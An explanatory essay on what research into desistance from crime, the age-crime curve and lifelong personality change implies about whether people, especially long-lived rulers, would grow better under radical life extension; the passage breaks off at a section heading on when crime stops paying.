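# What research on desistance from crime and lifelong personality change implies about values under radical life extension

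## Why research on ageing bears on people who might live for centuries

Most people who break the law when they are young stop as they get older. Criminologists call this process desistance: someone who has offended offends less and finally stops. On a graph of offending or arrest rates by age, known as the age-crime curve, the line rises in adolescence and later falls. The Marshall Project's *Too Old to Commit Crime* (2015) gives the usual reading, that nearly all offenders, violent ones included, grow out of crime before middle age. Psychologists who question ordinary adults describe a milder version of the same thing, in which people on average become calmer and more responsible. "Guys mellow" is the two-word version in Scientific American's *Is It Time to Rethink Life-without-Parole Sentencing?*

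Radical life extension would mean lengthening healthy human life far beyond today's maximum of about 122 years, to centuries or more, by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. No treatment yet does this in humans. If one did, the research on mellowing would seem to imply that people who are gentler at 70 than at 20 would be gentler still at 300. This inference matters most for a principal, meaning a person whose wishes others (officials, institutions or machines) carry out. A ruler who did not age might stay in power for centuries, which could lead to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values keeps control of the future for a very long time. People disagree about how bad that would be, partly because they disagree about whether the ruler would become a better person with age.

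*Longevity Induces Virtue*, an essay on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longevity research, makes a second optimistic argument. It argues that people with long and comfortable lives ahead have more to lose, so they have more reason to avoid physical danger, and that they also have more freedom to spend time on creative work. This argument is easy to confuse with the argument from mellowing, but it depends on the years a person has left rather than the years already lived. The two are hard to reconcile, because young men have the most life to lose and are also the ones who get into fights.

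Other people expect very long lives to lead to entrenchment. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, argued that people form their outlook early, that few can really change it later, and that vigorous elders would have no obvious reason to make way. Some expect drift instead, with values changing over the centuries in no particular direction. A third view is that the worst people don't change at all. The psychologist Martin Sellbom, quoted by Medical Xpress (2022), contrasted this view with the general idea that offenders burn out.

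### Behaviour, personality traits and values

A man who fought outside bars every month when he was 20 might, at 45, not have hit anyone in years. His police record would be the same under any of three explanations. Perhaps he is tired, his knees hurt, and he would now lose. Perhaps he has a wife, two children and a job he would lose if convicted. Or perhaps he has come to think it is wrong to hurt people for looking at him the wrong way.

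It stops being the same once somebody changes his situation. Give the tired man back the body he had at 20 and he may well go back to the bar. The family man will probably stay peaceful as long as he has the family and as long as the law can reach him; make him rich and untouchable and nobody should be confident. Only in the third case has the man himself come to want something different, and only there is it reasonable to hope that the change would survive a new body and a great deal of power. (Even then it's a hope. People do abandon convictions.)

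In the first two cases his behaviour changed but, as far as anyone can tell, his values did not. Values here are what a person considers worth pursuing or respecting. They also differ from personality traits. Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, define traits as relatively enduring patterns of thoughts, feelings, strivings and behaviours that distinguish people from one another. Psychologists usually measure traits by questionnaire and sort them into the "Big Five": openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). If the man at the bar had become slower to anger, his traits would have changed, but he might still believe that an insult deserves a punch.

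A person can have useful traits and very bad values. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be orderly and dependable, makes a person better at most tasks, so a conscientious official will carry out even a cruel policy on time. A calm tyrant may be less dangerous to the people near him than a furious one, but his subjects need to know what he wants.

A person's values can also be better than their conduct suggests. The essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* contends that much of the conduct that makes leaders' values look evil, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals, is what they must do to stay in power. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. Whether or not the essay's conclusion is right, its argument relies on the same point as the retired brawler example,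 that conduct is weak evidence about values until one knows what the conduct was for.

### Five things that arrive together

"Age" looks like a single quantity, but a person who gets older undergoes at least five things at once.

- The body ages. Strength, hormones and the brain all change.
- Experience accumulates, including mistakes, losses and whatever the person learned from them.
- The time left shrinks. A person's time horizon, meaning how much time the person believes is left, shortens with it.
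- Social roles change, from pupil to worker, parent, boss, pensioner.
- The year of birth stays fixed, but it differs between the old and the young at any given moment. Today's 80-year-olds had a different childhood from today's 20-year-olds.

The President's Council on Bioethics described ageing as having "two contradictory faces": the body declines while, with luck, understanding grows. People who want to stop ageing want to stop the decline and keep the understanding. That is possible only if the good changes do not depend on the decline, which is in doubt.

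The psychologist David Lykken joked, in a remark that Scientific American repeats, that society could prevent a large part of all crime by putting able-bodied young men into cryogenic sleep from the age of 12 through 28. Freezing stops the body from maturing, so the men would wake with the brains, hormones and experience of 12-year-old boys, and their crimes would only be delayed by sixteen years. If their bodies instead matured while they slept, they would wake as grown men who had never held a job or regretted a fight. Whether the scheme worked would then depend on how much of the usual improvement with age comes from the body alone.

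Ordinary life never runs that experiment, because the five things move more or less in step. Radical life extension would run a version of it. Consider a woman of 200 whose body stopped ageing at 25:

| What comes with age | A person of 75 today | A 200-year-old with the body of a 25-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily ageing | Far along | None since young adulthood |
| Experience | 75 years of it | 200 years, as far as memory keeps it |
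| Time left | Perhaps a decade | Perhaps centuries |
| Social roles | Often retired, often a grandparent | Open: a fifth career, or the same office for 150 years |
| Year of birth | Shared with a dwindling group | Two centuries back, with the upbringing of that time |

She has lived far longer than anyone now alive, but she has the body of a 25-year-old. Her time horizon may be longer than that of any 25-year-old today, and it need not shrink as she gets older. If accidents and similar causes gave her a fixed one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year, she could expect to live another thousand years, whether she was 25 or 200.

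A finding that older people are kinder means little for a woman who lives for centuries without growing old until we know which of five possible causes made them kinder. If experience did, she has had more of it than anyone, though it may have stopped making her kinder long ago. If weakening bodies did, she would not benefit, because hers does not weaken. If people become generous because they sense the end approaching, she may be less generous than an ordinary pensioner. If social roles make people kinder, the effect would depend on her society, since she may never become a parent or hand over her job. If today's old people are kinder only because of when they grew up, more years would not make her kinder. For every finding about age, we need to ask what caused the change and whether that cause would still operate in someone who did not grow old.

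The entrenchment argument should be examined in the same way. The President's Council on Bioethics warned of a society set in its ways and named several causes. The first is that beliefs form early, which depends on birth year and experience. Another is that familiarity dulls people "no matter how healthy" they are, which also depends on experience. A third is that elders would keep their posts because their strength would not fail, which depends on roles. Ending bodily ageing would not remove any of these causes. But if some of the rigidity of old people comes from ageing brains, a treatment that kept the brain young would remove that part, and the danger would be smaller than the Council's observation of today's old people suggests.

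Long life could also change people's values through causes that no study of ordinary ageing could have detected. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, worries about a society in which only the wealthy get the treatment. They might come to see poor people, with their short lives, as less deserving of moral consideration, and this change would result from longevity rather than from ageing itself.

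### Different kinds of long life

Much depends on how the treatment extends life. Curing diseases one at a time would not enable people to live to 200. The President's Council on Bioethics estimated that American life expectancy would be about 90 even if diabetes, all cardiovascular disease and all cancer were eliminated. Living for several centuries would require intervening in ageing itself, which could take several forms.

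One form of life extension would hold the body at young adulthood. The person would grow up at the normal speed and then stay physically 25 or 30 for as long as the treatment lasts. The chosen age matters because, if the hormones and reflexes of a 25-year-old contribute to violence, holding the body at 25 would preserve them, while holding it at 50 would not.

Another possibility is a slower ageing process. In one variant, which the Council compared to stretching a rubber band, every stage of life lengthens in proportion. If life doubled in length, a stage that now runs from 15 to 25 would run from 30 to 50. If the bodily changes of those years make people reckless, they would be reckless for twenty years instead of ten and would mellow later. They would still mellow, though, whereas people whose bodies were held at 25 might not. The Council also imagined a long prime followed by a normal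 decline, and a long healthy life with a very sudden end. In both, a person could live for a century or more with no bodily sign that time was short.

Mental enhancement is a separate matter from long life, although writers on the future often discuss them together. A person might sharpen their memory or reasoning, or directly adjust their temper, empathy or convictions. Someone who could adjust their temper would not have to wait for age to make them calmer. They could also reverse that change, or fix their present values so that no later experience could alter them. Evidence about how people change with age when they cannot edit themselves would then tell us much less, because the person's values would depend on which changes they chose to make.

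### How researchers measure change with age

Suppose five people take a test of agreeableness (roughly, warmth and consideration for others) at 25 and score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. When they retake it at 45, each scores 5 points higher, so the group's average has risen from 50 to 55. Psychologists call this mean-level change, the rise or fall of a group's average as its members age. They often express it in standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of how spread out a group's scores are. On a test with an SD of 10, a rise of 5 points is half an SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, that rise would move a person from the middle of the original group to above about 69 per cent of it.

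Everyone in the example kept the same rank. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another over time. Researchers measure it as the correlation between scores on the first test and the second, which here is 1. Now suppose the second scores for the same five people, in the same order, had been 60, 30, 50, 70 and 40. The average would still be 50, so there would be no mean-level change, but four of the five people would have changed rank and the correlation would be 0.

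Average change and the stability of people's rank order are different measures, and people who reason about long-lived rulers need both. If the average rises and rank order is perfectly stable, the harshest person improves but is still the harshest in the group. If stability is low, we can predict little about where a given person will end up, even if we know how the average will change. Bleidorn and colleagues treat individual differences in change as a third question, because some people move against the trend. A particular ruler may be one of them.

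Researchers use two basic designs to study how people change with age. A cross-sectional study compares people of different ages at one time, while a longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly. Cross-sectional studies are quick, but they can make differences between generations look like changes with age. In a hypothetical country where no adult ever changes, suppose people born in 1950 score 60 for kindness, people born in 1970 score 50 and people born in 1990 score 40. A survey in 2020 would find that 30-year-olds score 40, 50-year-olds 50 and 70-year-olds 60, as if people gained ten points of kindness every twenty years. But in 2040, the people born in 1990 would be 50 years old and still score 40.

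A difference like this, which comes from when people were born rather than how old they are, is a cohort effect. Following the same people over time avoids this problem but creates another. If people born in 1970 score 40 in 2000 and 50 in 2020, they may have mellowed with age, or people of all ages in the country may have become gentler over those twenty years, which would be a period effect. Longitudinal studies also lose people, who die, move away or stop answering. If the angriest participants leave first, the average improves even though no individual has. This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who enters or leaves the group studied.

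Bell's teaching slides, *Age Period Cohort models*, illustrate the three explanations with a dialogue borrowed from Suzuki. A man feels tired and blames his age. His younger colleague suggests the stress of a bad year for business, a period effect, and then admits to being exhausted too. The older man switches to a cohort explanation, replying that he could work all day at his colleague's age and that young people nowadays complain too much.

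Combining the designs by following many cohorts for many years does not fully separate the effects of age, calendar year and birth year. Columbia Public Health's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* explains that a person's age and the calendar year together determine the birth year, so the three cannot vary independently. Suppose kindness rises by one point with each year of age and nothing else affects it. In a second world, age has no effect, but everyone gains one point each calendar year, and each later year of birth lowers a person's score by one point. Because age is calendar year minus birth year, the two worlds produce identical scores for every person at every date.

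Data alone cannot decide between these two explanations. Bell (2019), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, concludes that nobody can estimate the straight-line part of age, period and cohort effects without strong assumptions about at least one of them, and that methods advertised as a solution rely on unstated assumptions of this kind. Bends and peaks in a trend are easier to assign than steady slopes. If ageing itself makes people kinder, someone who lives to 200 will go on getting kinder whatever happens around her, but if the change comes from her society, she will stop when it does.

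Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of age from that of year of birth by making a good assumption, for instance when they have independent reason to think that no relevant change affected the country as a whole. The age effect they find is real, but it combines the effects of an ageing body, accumulated experience, having less time left to live and changing roles, which are hard to separate using statistics on people who age normally.

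## Crime rates by age

An age-crime curve shows the arrest rate at each age. Researchers divide one year's arrests at each age by the number of people of that age, so that larger age groups don't seem more prone to crime just because of their size. Sawyer (2019), of the campaign group Prison Policy Initiative, plotted the curve for violent offences in the United States in 2018. The arrest rate rose steeply from the early teens, peaked at 300 per 100,000 people among those aged 20 to 24, and fell steadily in the older groups.

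Researchers can also count convictions or ask people what they have done. Matthews and Minton (2017), in *Rethinking one of criminology's 'brute facts'*, used Scottish convictions and warn that such records are best understood as showing official reactions to offending. In these records, a burglar who learns to avoid the police looks the same as one who has stopped. Surveys avoid that problem, and Oberwittler and Svensson (2025), in *The International Youth Crime Drop*, prefer them for the petty offences that dominate youth crime, most of which never reach the police. But the long-running surveys tend to miss the most serious young offenders, and they question schoolchildren, so researchers who want a curve for the whole of adult life have to rely mostly on police and court records.

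### The claim that the curve is the same everywhere

In *Age and the Explanation of Crime* (1983), the criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson argued that the age distribution of crime hardly varies with social conditions. They considered it one of the "brute facts" of criminology that offending everywhere peaks in the teens, drops quickly and then keeps falling. In *Criminal Behavior and Age* (1997), Tittle and Grasmick split this thesis into three separately testable hypotheses: the curve has the same shape everywhere, no social-science variable explains it, and the other causes of crime work the same way at every age.

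The argument was aimed at criminologists who attributed the decline to things like jobs and marriage. If the curve has the same shape in a society where people marry at 18 and in one where they marry at 30, marriage can't explain the decline. The remaining candidate is age itself, presumably through the biology of maturing and aging.

*Distinction Between Crime and Criminality* (Hirschi and Gottfredson, 1986) separates crimes, which are events, from criminality, which is a person's tendency to commit them. Hirschi and Gottfredson, the best-known defenders of the age-crime curve, thought the tendency probably stays the same through life while the crimes become rarer for biological reasons. On this account, the curve is not evidence that people improve with age.

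If bodily change explains why offending falls with age, a longer life would not by itself improve people. Maturation alone could not explain the whole decline, because it is over by the end of the twenties and, under the thesis, offending falls throughout life. Some of the decline would therefore have to come from later bodily ageing. If a woman's body stopped ageing at 25, her rate of offending would stop falling too, and for centuries she would offend at a rate that today's 25-year-olds soon drop below.

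A fair test needs large differences between societies. Hirschi and Gottfredson knew that the age-crime curve varied slightly, and Matthews and Minton explain that the debate in the 1980s was about whether this variation was meaningful.

### Countries where offending peaks later

The differences are large. *International and Historical Variation in the Age-Crime Curve* (2025), published in the *Annual Review of Criminology*, reviewed historical and cross-national evidence and found that outside the United States, offending usually peaked after adolescence and was spread widely across adulthood. The share of teenagers who broke the law was typically much lower than the thesis implied, and adult crime was often common and serious.

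In an early test, *Age and its relation to crime in Taiwan and the United States*, Steffensmeier, Zhong and Lu (2017) expected Taiwan's age-crime curve to differ from the American one because Taiwan has a more collectivist culture. They found a curve that differed clearly from both the American one and the predicted one. A follow-up by Steffensmeier, Lu and Schwartz (2021), *Gender Variation in the Age-Crime Relation in Cross-National Context*, examined men and women separately. Within each country, their curves had very similar shapes, but both Taiwanese curves were flatter and shifted toward older ages compared with both American ones. This is hard to reconcile with a simple hormonal explanation, under which Taiwanese men's timing should resemble American men's more than Taiwanese women's.

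The most detailed figures come from South Korea. Lu (2024) analysed forty years of arrests of people aged 15 to 54 in *Examining the stability and change in age-crime relation in South Korea, 1980–2019*. The age group with the highest arrest rate was as follows.

| Offence | 1980–84 | 2010–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 35–39 | 45–49 |
| Homicide | 25–29 | 45–49 |
| Fraud | 35–39 | 45–49 |
| Theft and robbery | 15–19 | 15–19 |

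Among Koreans born around 1965, the homicide arrest rate rose from 2.0 per 100,000 in their late teens to 3.6 in their early thirties and 4.0 in their late forties, then fell to 3.2 in their early fifties. These rates are low, but they rose during the decades when people are expected to mellow.

Lu gives three reasons to doubt that the late peaks appear only because Korean police let teenagers off. With everyone under 20 removed from the data, rates for all crimes except theft still rise well past young adulthood. Homicide is hard for any police force to overlook. The same police also arrest many teenagers for theft, so they are unlikely to be ignoring teenagers in general. Together these reasons are fairly convincing. The late peaks also remain after Lu adjusts for period and cohort effects, but this deserves less weight because the method defines a cohort effect as a departure from what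 age and calendar year would predict, an assumption of the kind Bell warned about.

Lu's explanation is that Korean society supervises adolescents closely and leaves the middle-aged largely alone. Even if that explanation is incomplete, a Korean body at 47 has aged about as much as an American one, so the bodily ageing of the first five decades can't be enough by itself to stop people assaulting each other. Ageing may still make assault less likely but be outweighed by a stronger influence. Theft is the exception, and it is consistent with a weaker version of the thesis, because Korean teenagers steal phones and bicycles and mostly stop in their early twenties, much as American ones do. Lu points to social causes here too, such as dropping out of school and falling in with other delinquents.

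### Why the American peak has moved

The United States was supposed to be the model case, and its curve has changed too. *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* (2024) compared male arrest rates between 1985 and 2019. The traditional curve peaks at about 18, but in 2019 the overall rate peaked at 27. *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025) puts the peak age of arrest in 2024 at 32. (The figure of 27 is for men only, so the two should not be read as a jump of five years in five years.)

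A fall in teenage arrests is a simpler explanation for the older age profile of arrests than the idea that Americans now take longer to grow up. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) reports that the juvenile arrest rate in 2024 was 75 per cent below its 1996 peak, despite a small rise since 2020. In *Minor Role IV*, Butts and Moreno (2025) found that arrests for violent crime fell between 1995 and 2024 by 67 per cent among under-18s, 58 per cent among people aged 18 to 24, and only 21 per cent among those aged 25 and over.

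When each new generation is more law-abiding than the last, this cohort effect moves the peak of a single year's age-crime curve to older ages, even if individuals still start to offend less at the same age as before. Violent felony arrest figures from the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) illustrate this. Californians born between 1982 and 1986 showed the familiar decline with age, from 1,455 arrests per 100,000 at ages 18 to 22 to 1,167 five years later and 957 five years after that. Californians born between 1997 and 2001 had a rate of only 840 at ages 18 to 22, when rates are normally highest, so the older group's rate was still higher even after ten years of decline.

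Much of the youthful peak therefore reappears when birth cohorts are followed over time. *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* found the old curve still visible in the national data when sorted by year of birth. The analysis of the 2024 arrests reached the same conclusion for burglary and larceny (ordinary theft). Those peaks appear to come at older ages because today's thirty-somethings belong to generations that were more inclined to steal. The peaks for murder, robbery, rape and car theft had stayed near the historical norm.

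Aggravated assault, meaning a serious attack, often with a weapon, is harder to interpret. Its peak has also moved to older ages, but the evidence that differences between generations account for this is ambiguous. People now in their thirties may belong to an unusually violent generation that is calming down with age as usual, or people may now keep committing assaults until later in life. This uncertainty matters for the question of mellowing because assault is closer than burglary to what people mean when they say that men calm down.

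Researchers disagree about how much the peak has moved. *Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* (2025) covers multiple offences from 1980 to 2019 and still reports peaks in the late teens, with flatter curves for minor offences. Minor offences make up a large share of all arrests, which probably explains how the overall peak can shift while the peaks for many serious crimes do not. Rates in middle age also change over time. The same study found that arrest rates in middle age had risen, and Matthews and Minton found a similar pattern in Scotland, where convictions between 1989 and 2011 fell among the young and rose among people from their mid-twenties to mid-forties, with a proportionally larger rise among women.

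A birth cohort's crime rate also does not always decline at the usual age. Californians born between 1962 and 1966 had their highest rate of violent felony arrests at 28 to 32, because they reached those ages in 1994, near the top of a national wave of violence. The conditions of those years outweighed whatever was calming them. The peak age for murder can also vary widely within one country. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Homicide Age-Crime Curve* (2026), the peak age of accused killers in the United States was 19 for Black people, 18 for Hispanic people and 31 for non-Hispanic White people. A biological clock shared by all humans would not produce a gap of twelve years or more between groups.

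### Why teenagers became more law-abiding

Oberwittler and Svensson report that police-recorded youth crime dropped by 50 to 75 per cent from its peak in many rich countries. Part of the drop reflects changes in how the authorities dealt with juveniles. In England and Wales, the number of young people entering the justice system for the first time fell by almost 90 per cent between 2007 and 2019, far too much for a change in behaviour alone to explain, and official policy during those years was to keep juveniles out of the system. But offending reported by teenagers themselves also fell, by 35 to 40 per cent in the United States and Sweden between the 1990s and 2015. In school surveys covering 36 countries, the share of boys who had been in at least three fights in the past year declined after 2002 in every country but one, on average by about a third by 2022. The decline in youth crime seems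 to have levelled off since about 2015, and self-reported property crime has risen again in several European countries.

Teenage biology can't have changed enough in twenty years to explain the fall in offending. Studies in the United States, Sweden and Finland checked which changes in teenagers' lives coincided with this fall. Teenagers spent less time hanging around with friends with nothing planned, and they drank less alcohol. These two changes accounted for more of the fall than all the other factors measured, including attitudes towards breaking rules. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a generation can become much better behaved mainly by spending its evenings differently, with a smaller change in what it thinks is right.

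Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, tested whether differences in childhood or character explained why one generation was arrested less than another. They compared the arrest records of 1,057 people from Chicago, some born between 1979 and 1988 and others between 1994 and 1996. About 74 per cent of the older cohort fell into the group that was rarely or never arrested, against 88 per cent of the younger cohort. Adjusting for self-control, family poverty, sex, ethnicity and immigrant background widened the gap. Being born a decade or so later made more difference to a person's arrest history than differences in self-control did. Arrest records therefore partly reflect the conditions people lived in as young adults.

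### Fraud and other crimes of position

Crimes that require a job, such as embezzlement, tend to come later in life than crimes such as robbery. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Age of Sentenced Individuals by Type of Crime*, which covers federal cases in fiscal year 2025, the average tax offender was 53. More than a quarter were over 60, and only six of the 409 were under 31. The Commission's *Securities and Investment Fraud* reports an average age of 51 and a median loss of about $3.7 million. For the much broader category in its *Theft, Property Destruction, and Fraud*, the average age was 42 and the median loss was about $240,000.

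These are ages at sentencing, and a complicated fraud can take years to carry out and more years to prosecute, so the offenders were younger when they began. An average age is also not a rate. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports from a 2026 study that 67 per cent of people who defrauded their employers were between 31 and 50, but people of those ages also hold many of the jobs. Lu's Korean figures are adjusted for population, and they show the fraud rate peaking at 45 to 49. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be just a result of who is employed, though these figures don't show whether a manager of 50 is more or less honest than a manager of 30 with the same access to the money.

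Access matters a great deal in workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), found that the median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times that from frauds by ordinary employees. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) found that falsified financial statements, which a junior clerk is seldom in a position to produce, were the rarest kind of workplace fraud and the most expensive.

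The people who commit such crimes tend to look like mature adults. According to *White Collar Crimes and Criminals*, they are better educated than common offenders, more often employed, more likely to own a home and less likely to have a criminal record, and their crimes need more planning and last longer. Of those sentenced for securities fraud in 2025, 86 per cent had little or no criminal history. People usually take a steady job and a clean record as signs that someone has settled down, but these also lead victims to trust a fraudster with their savings.

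Older people clearly commit fewer robberies and murders, at least in the United States. Arrest rates can't show whether they do less harm in total, because a stolen bicycle and an emptied pension fund each count as one offence, and because much of the damage that powerful people do is legal or goes unpunished. A ruler who orders a massacre will usually not appear in any country's arrest statistics. The fraud figures suggest that some harm depends on opportunity, and that opportunity tends to grow with seniority. At present, retirement and death end that opportunity. A person who could keep the same office for 150 years would not face that limit, and the age-crime curve gives no reason to expect that better values would replace it.

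### From rates to values

Both sides in the dispute over the invariance thesis can explain why crime falls with age without assuming that anyone's values improve. Hirschi and Gottfredson attribute the fall to biology and expect the underlying tendency to offend to remain. Their critics point to supervision, opportunities and what a society expects of people at each age. Some offenders may also come to think that hurting people is wrong, but crime rates don't measure that change.

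The curve also describes a small minority. In 1994, a year of high crime, Californians aged 18 to 22 had 1,712 violent felony arrests per 100,000 people, or fewer than two per hundred. The other 98 or so had no such arrest that year, so getting older could not improve their record. They may have become kinder or more callous over the next thirty years, but violent crime statistics would not show it. Most of the people who might one day hold great power for a long time will come from this law-abiding majority.

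Even among the minority, a crime rate doesn't show who changed. Suppose two towns each have a hundred young men who commit ten assaults a year apiece, and twenty years later the annual number of assaults in each town has halved. In one town, fifty of the men have stopped and the other fifty still commit ten a year. In the other, all hundred men still commit assaults, but only five a year each. The towns have identical age-crime curves, although only the first has men who gave up violence and may have had a change of heart. Researchers can tell the towns apart only by tracking individual men over time.

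## What happens to offenders followed for decades

Former prisoners who were older at release are less likely to be rearrested. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports in *The Effects of Aging on Recidivism Among Federal Offenders* that police rearrested 67.6 per cent of people released before age 21 within eight years, compared with 13.4 per cent of those released at 65 or older. But these figures compare different people, and a man who leaves prison at 66 after a tax fraud was probably never a young robber. Very few researchers have managed to follow the same robbers into old age.

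### Five hundred reform-school boys

The longest record of this kind began in Boston around 1940. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple at Harvard Law School, chose 500 white, mostly poor boys aged 10 to 17 from two Massachusetts reform schools and matched them with 500 boys with no record of delinquency. Their team interviewed the boys, their parents and their teachers, then followed up when the boys were about 25 and again at 32.

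Decades later, the sociologists Robert Sampson and John Laub followed up the 500 delinquents. They searched criminal records up to age 70, looked for death certificates, and tried to find the men themselves. According to Harvard Magazine, they found and interviewed 52 of them, about 35 years after anyone from the study had last seen them. In *Life-Course Desisters?* (2003), Sampson and Laub reported the share of the men arrested at least once in each period of life.

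| Age | Any arrest | Arrest for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| 17–24 | 84% | 33% |
| 40–49 | 44% | 14% |
| 60–69 | 12% | 3% |

The top row covers eight years and the others ten, so the true fall is a little steeper than it looks. Deaths and prison terms also complicate the figures. Still, 44 per cent of these boys got into trouble with the police in their forties, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost all offenders grow out of crime before middle age. They did grow out of it, but many took until their fifties or sixties.

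Many of the Boston men stopped offending. Sampson and Laub also looked at 46 men who had offended in every period and found that they too offended less as they aged.

### The boys who were expected to carry on

Ten years before those results appeared, the psychologist Terrie Moffitt had argued in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior* (1993) that some offenders would not follow this pattern. She proposed that 16-year-old delinquents are of two kinds, though they behave alike. Most are ordinary teenagers who have adult bodies but no adult privileges. They copy the boys who seem to have gained those privileges early, and they stop once adult life becomes available to them. A few, perhaps one male in twenty, started as small children. Moffitt traced their trouble to subtle problems in brain function combined with a bad home, each making the other worse. In her account,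 such a boy's character stays the same as he ages, but he expresses it in different acts. He bites other children at four, shoplifts at ten, steals cars at 16 and beats his own children at 30.

If she was right, it should be possible to pick these boys out in childhood and find that they keep offending as they age. Sampson and Laub tested this by scoring the Boston boys on early misbehaviour, temperament, intelligence and other warning signs, then comparing the fifth with the worst scores against the rest. The high-risk boys were arrested more often, but their arrests rose and fell at much the same ages as the other boys' did, and no combination of childhood measures identified a group whose offending stayed level.

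In a 2006 review of research on her theory, Moffitt replied that she had never predicted a level rate of offending into old age. She had expected these men to continue longer than their contemporaries, and they did. She also pointed out that a boy had to be in serious trouble to be sent to reform school in the 1940s, so nearly all of the 500 may have belonged to her persistent type, leaving hardly any ordinary delinquents for comparison. Both points seem fair. They also make the theory less frightening, because "persistent" offenders are now those who take longer to stop.

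Two studies that began with ordinary children avoid the reform-school problem. One follows about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Moffitt and her colleagues found that, at 26, the men who had been antisocial since childhood were more violent and had more mental-health and drug problems than the men who had become antisocial as teenagers. The later starters were still more impulsive than other men and committed more property crime. Follow-ups in the participants' thirties also support the idea that early starters are worse off, but nobody in the study is old yet.

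The other study follows 411 boys from South London, most of them born in 1953. David Farrington and colleagues reported in 2006 that about 7 per cent of them had committed half of the group's recorded offences by the age of 50. These chronic offenders' convictions ran, on average, from the age of 14 to 35. Of all the men convicted both before and after turning 21, 65 per cent were leading successful lives at 48 by the researchers' criteria, which included steady work, settled housing and moderate drinking.

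This evidence suggests that even the worst offenders can change their conduct. Their character may still stay the same, since a man can keep the same disposition and act on it less. We can also infer little about rulers from this type of offender, because the boys Moffitt described do badly at school, lose jobs and get caught. A cruel man who is clever, patient and well organised is more likely to end up running a country, and her childhood measures would not have identified him.

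### Maturation, and a test of what explains it

In an earlier follow-up of adult offenders, the Gluecks found that ageing was the only factor clearly associated with reform, and they explained this as maturation. Shover (1983), in *Age and the Changing Criminal Involvement of Ordinary Property Offenders*, quotes the British social scientist Barbara Wootton's objection that "a label has been mistaken for an explanation". Her objection has merit, but maturation is a real cause if it means that the brain and body finish developing. Finishing that development requires no change in what a person values, and it happens only once, however long the person lives.

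For thirty years hardly anyone tested Hirschi and Gottfredson's claim that social science could not explain the effect of age on crime. Gary Sweeten, Alex Piquero and Laurence Steinberg did so with data from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,300 serious juvenile offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia for seven years. At each round, interviewers measured 40 things that might change as a teenager grows up, from gang membership to the perceived drawbacks of crime. The researchers estimated how much of the fall in offending between ages 15 and 25 would remain if those 40 things had not changed.

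*Age and the decline in crime* (2013), a summary from Arizona State University, reports that the measured changes explained more than two-thirds of the drop in crime with age, leaving a little under a third unexplained. It also breaks the result down by theory.

| What changed | Share of the drop it could explain |
|---|---|
| Delinquent friends, peer pressure, gangs | 49% |
| Strains such as homelessness, or being or seeing a victim | 40% |
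| Social ties and controls: partners, children, school, probation | 26% |
| Psychological maturity, including impulse control | 24% |

The shares add up to 139 per cent because they overlap. A boy who leaves a gang also sees fewer people get beaten up, so the same improvement can count toward both of the top rows. It is also unclear whether losing touch with delinquent friends makes a young man stop stealing, or whether he loses touch with them because he has stopped.

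Changes in moral outlook played a small part in this. The measure closest to values was moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses for hurting people, and it was one ingredient of the 24 per cent, alongside impulse control and self-regulation. The unexplained part could also include some change in values, though it could include almost anything else. The offenders' company and surroundings contributed most. Those matter at any age, but they wouldn't automatically improve over centuries of life, and having had gentle friends long ago would give no particular protection to someone whose friends are now violent.

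### Marriage, work and the army

Sampson and Laub argue that people stop offending when they acquire something that crime would put at risk, a mechanism they call informal social control. A wife notices when her husband is out at three in the morning, a foreman expects him at eight, and after a few years he has a lot to lose. Some of the Boston men described no decision to reform. They had put so much into a marriage or a job that they had stopped offending before they realized it, which Laub and Sampson call desistance by default.

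Military service worked differently. Many of the men served in the 1940s and 1950s, and for some, service cut them off from their old neighbourhood and friends, put them under discipline, and let them be known for something other than their record. Sampson and Laub found in 1996 that overseas duty and training under the G.I. Bill, which funded veterans' education, improved the men's later work and job stability, and that the G.I. Bill helped the former delinquents most. These men served in a particular period and received generous benefits afterwards. Service that left men addicted or traumatised would be unlikely to have the same effect.

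In *Understanding Desistance from Crime* (2001), Laub and Sampson concede that the research linking marriage and work to desistance "is not strong or convincing", and cite a review that found no clear proof that marrying and having children makes crime less likely. They later produced better evidence with Christopher Wimer. In 2006, they compared the same Boston men in married and unmarried periods and estimated that marriage cut the odds of crime by about 35 per cent.

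Using Norwegian records, Torbjørn Skardhamar and colleagues found that most of the fall in men's offending around marriage came before the wedding. Similarly, most repeat offenders who found steady work had already stopped offending, and fewer than 2 per cent were active offenders who got a job and then reformed. Courtship may explain some of the fall before the wedding, but it looks as if men often settle down first and then become the sort of person somebody will marry or hire. *Can Persistent Offenders Acquire Virtue?* (Bottoms and Shapland, 2014) describes work by two Dutch researchers who found that marriage and employment did reduce crime, but accounted for only a small part of the decline in young adulthood.

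None of this requires the man's values to change, although living with someone for years may change them. Over a life of centuries, he could marry and find work many times, and also divorce and lose jobs many times. The 35 per cent estimate compares a man's married periods with his single ones, so it doesn't show how he will behave after the marriage ends. Informal control also requires someone who can withhold something, as the foreman can by firing the burglar, and it is less clear who could do this to a head of state in his second century of office.

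### When crime stops paying

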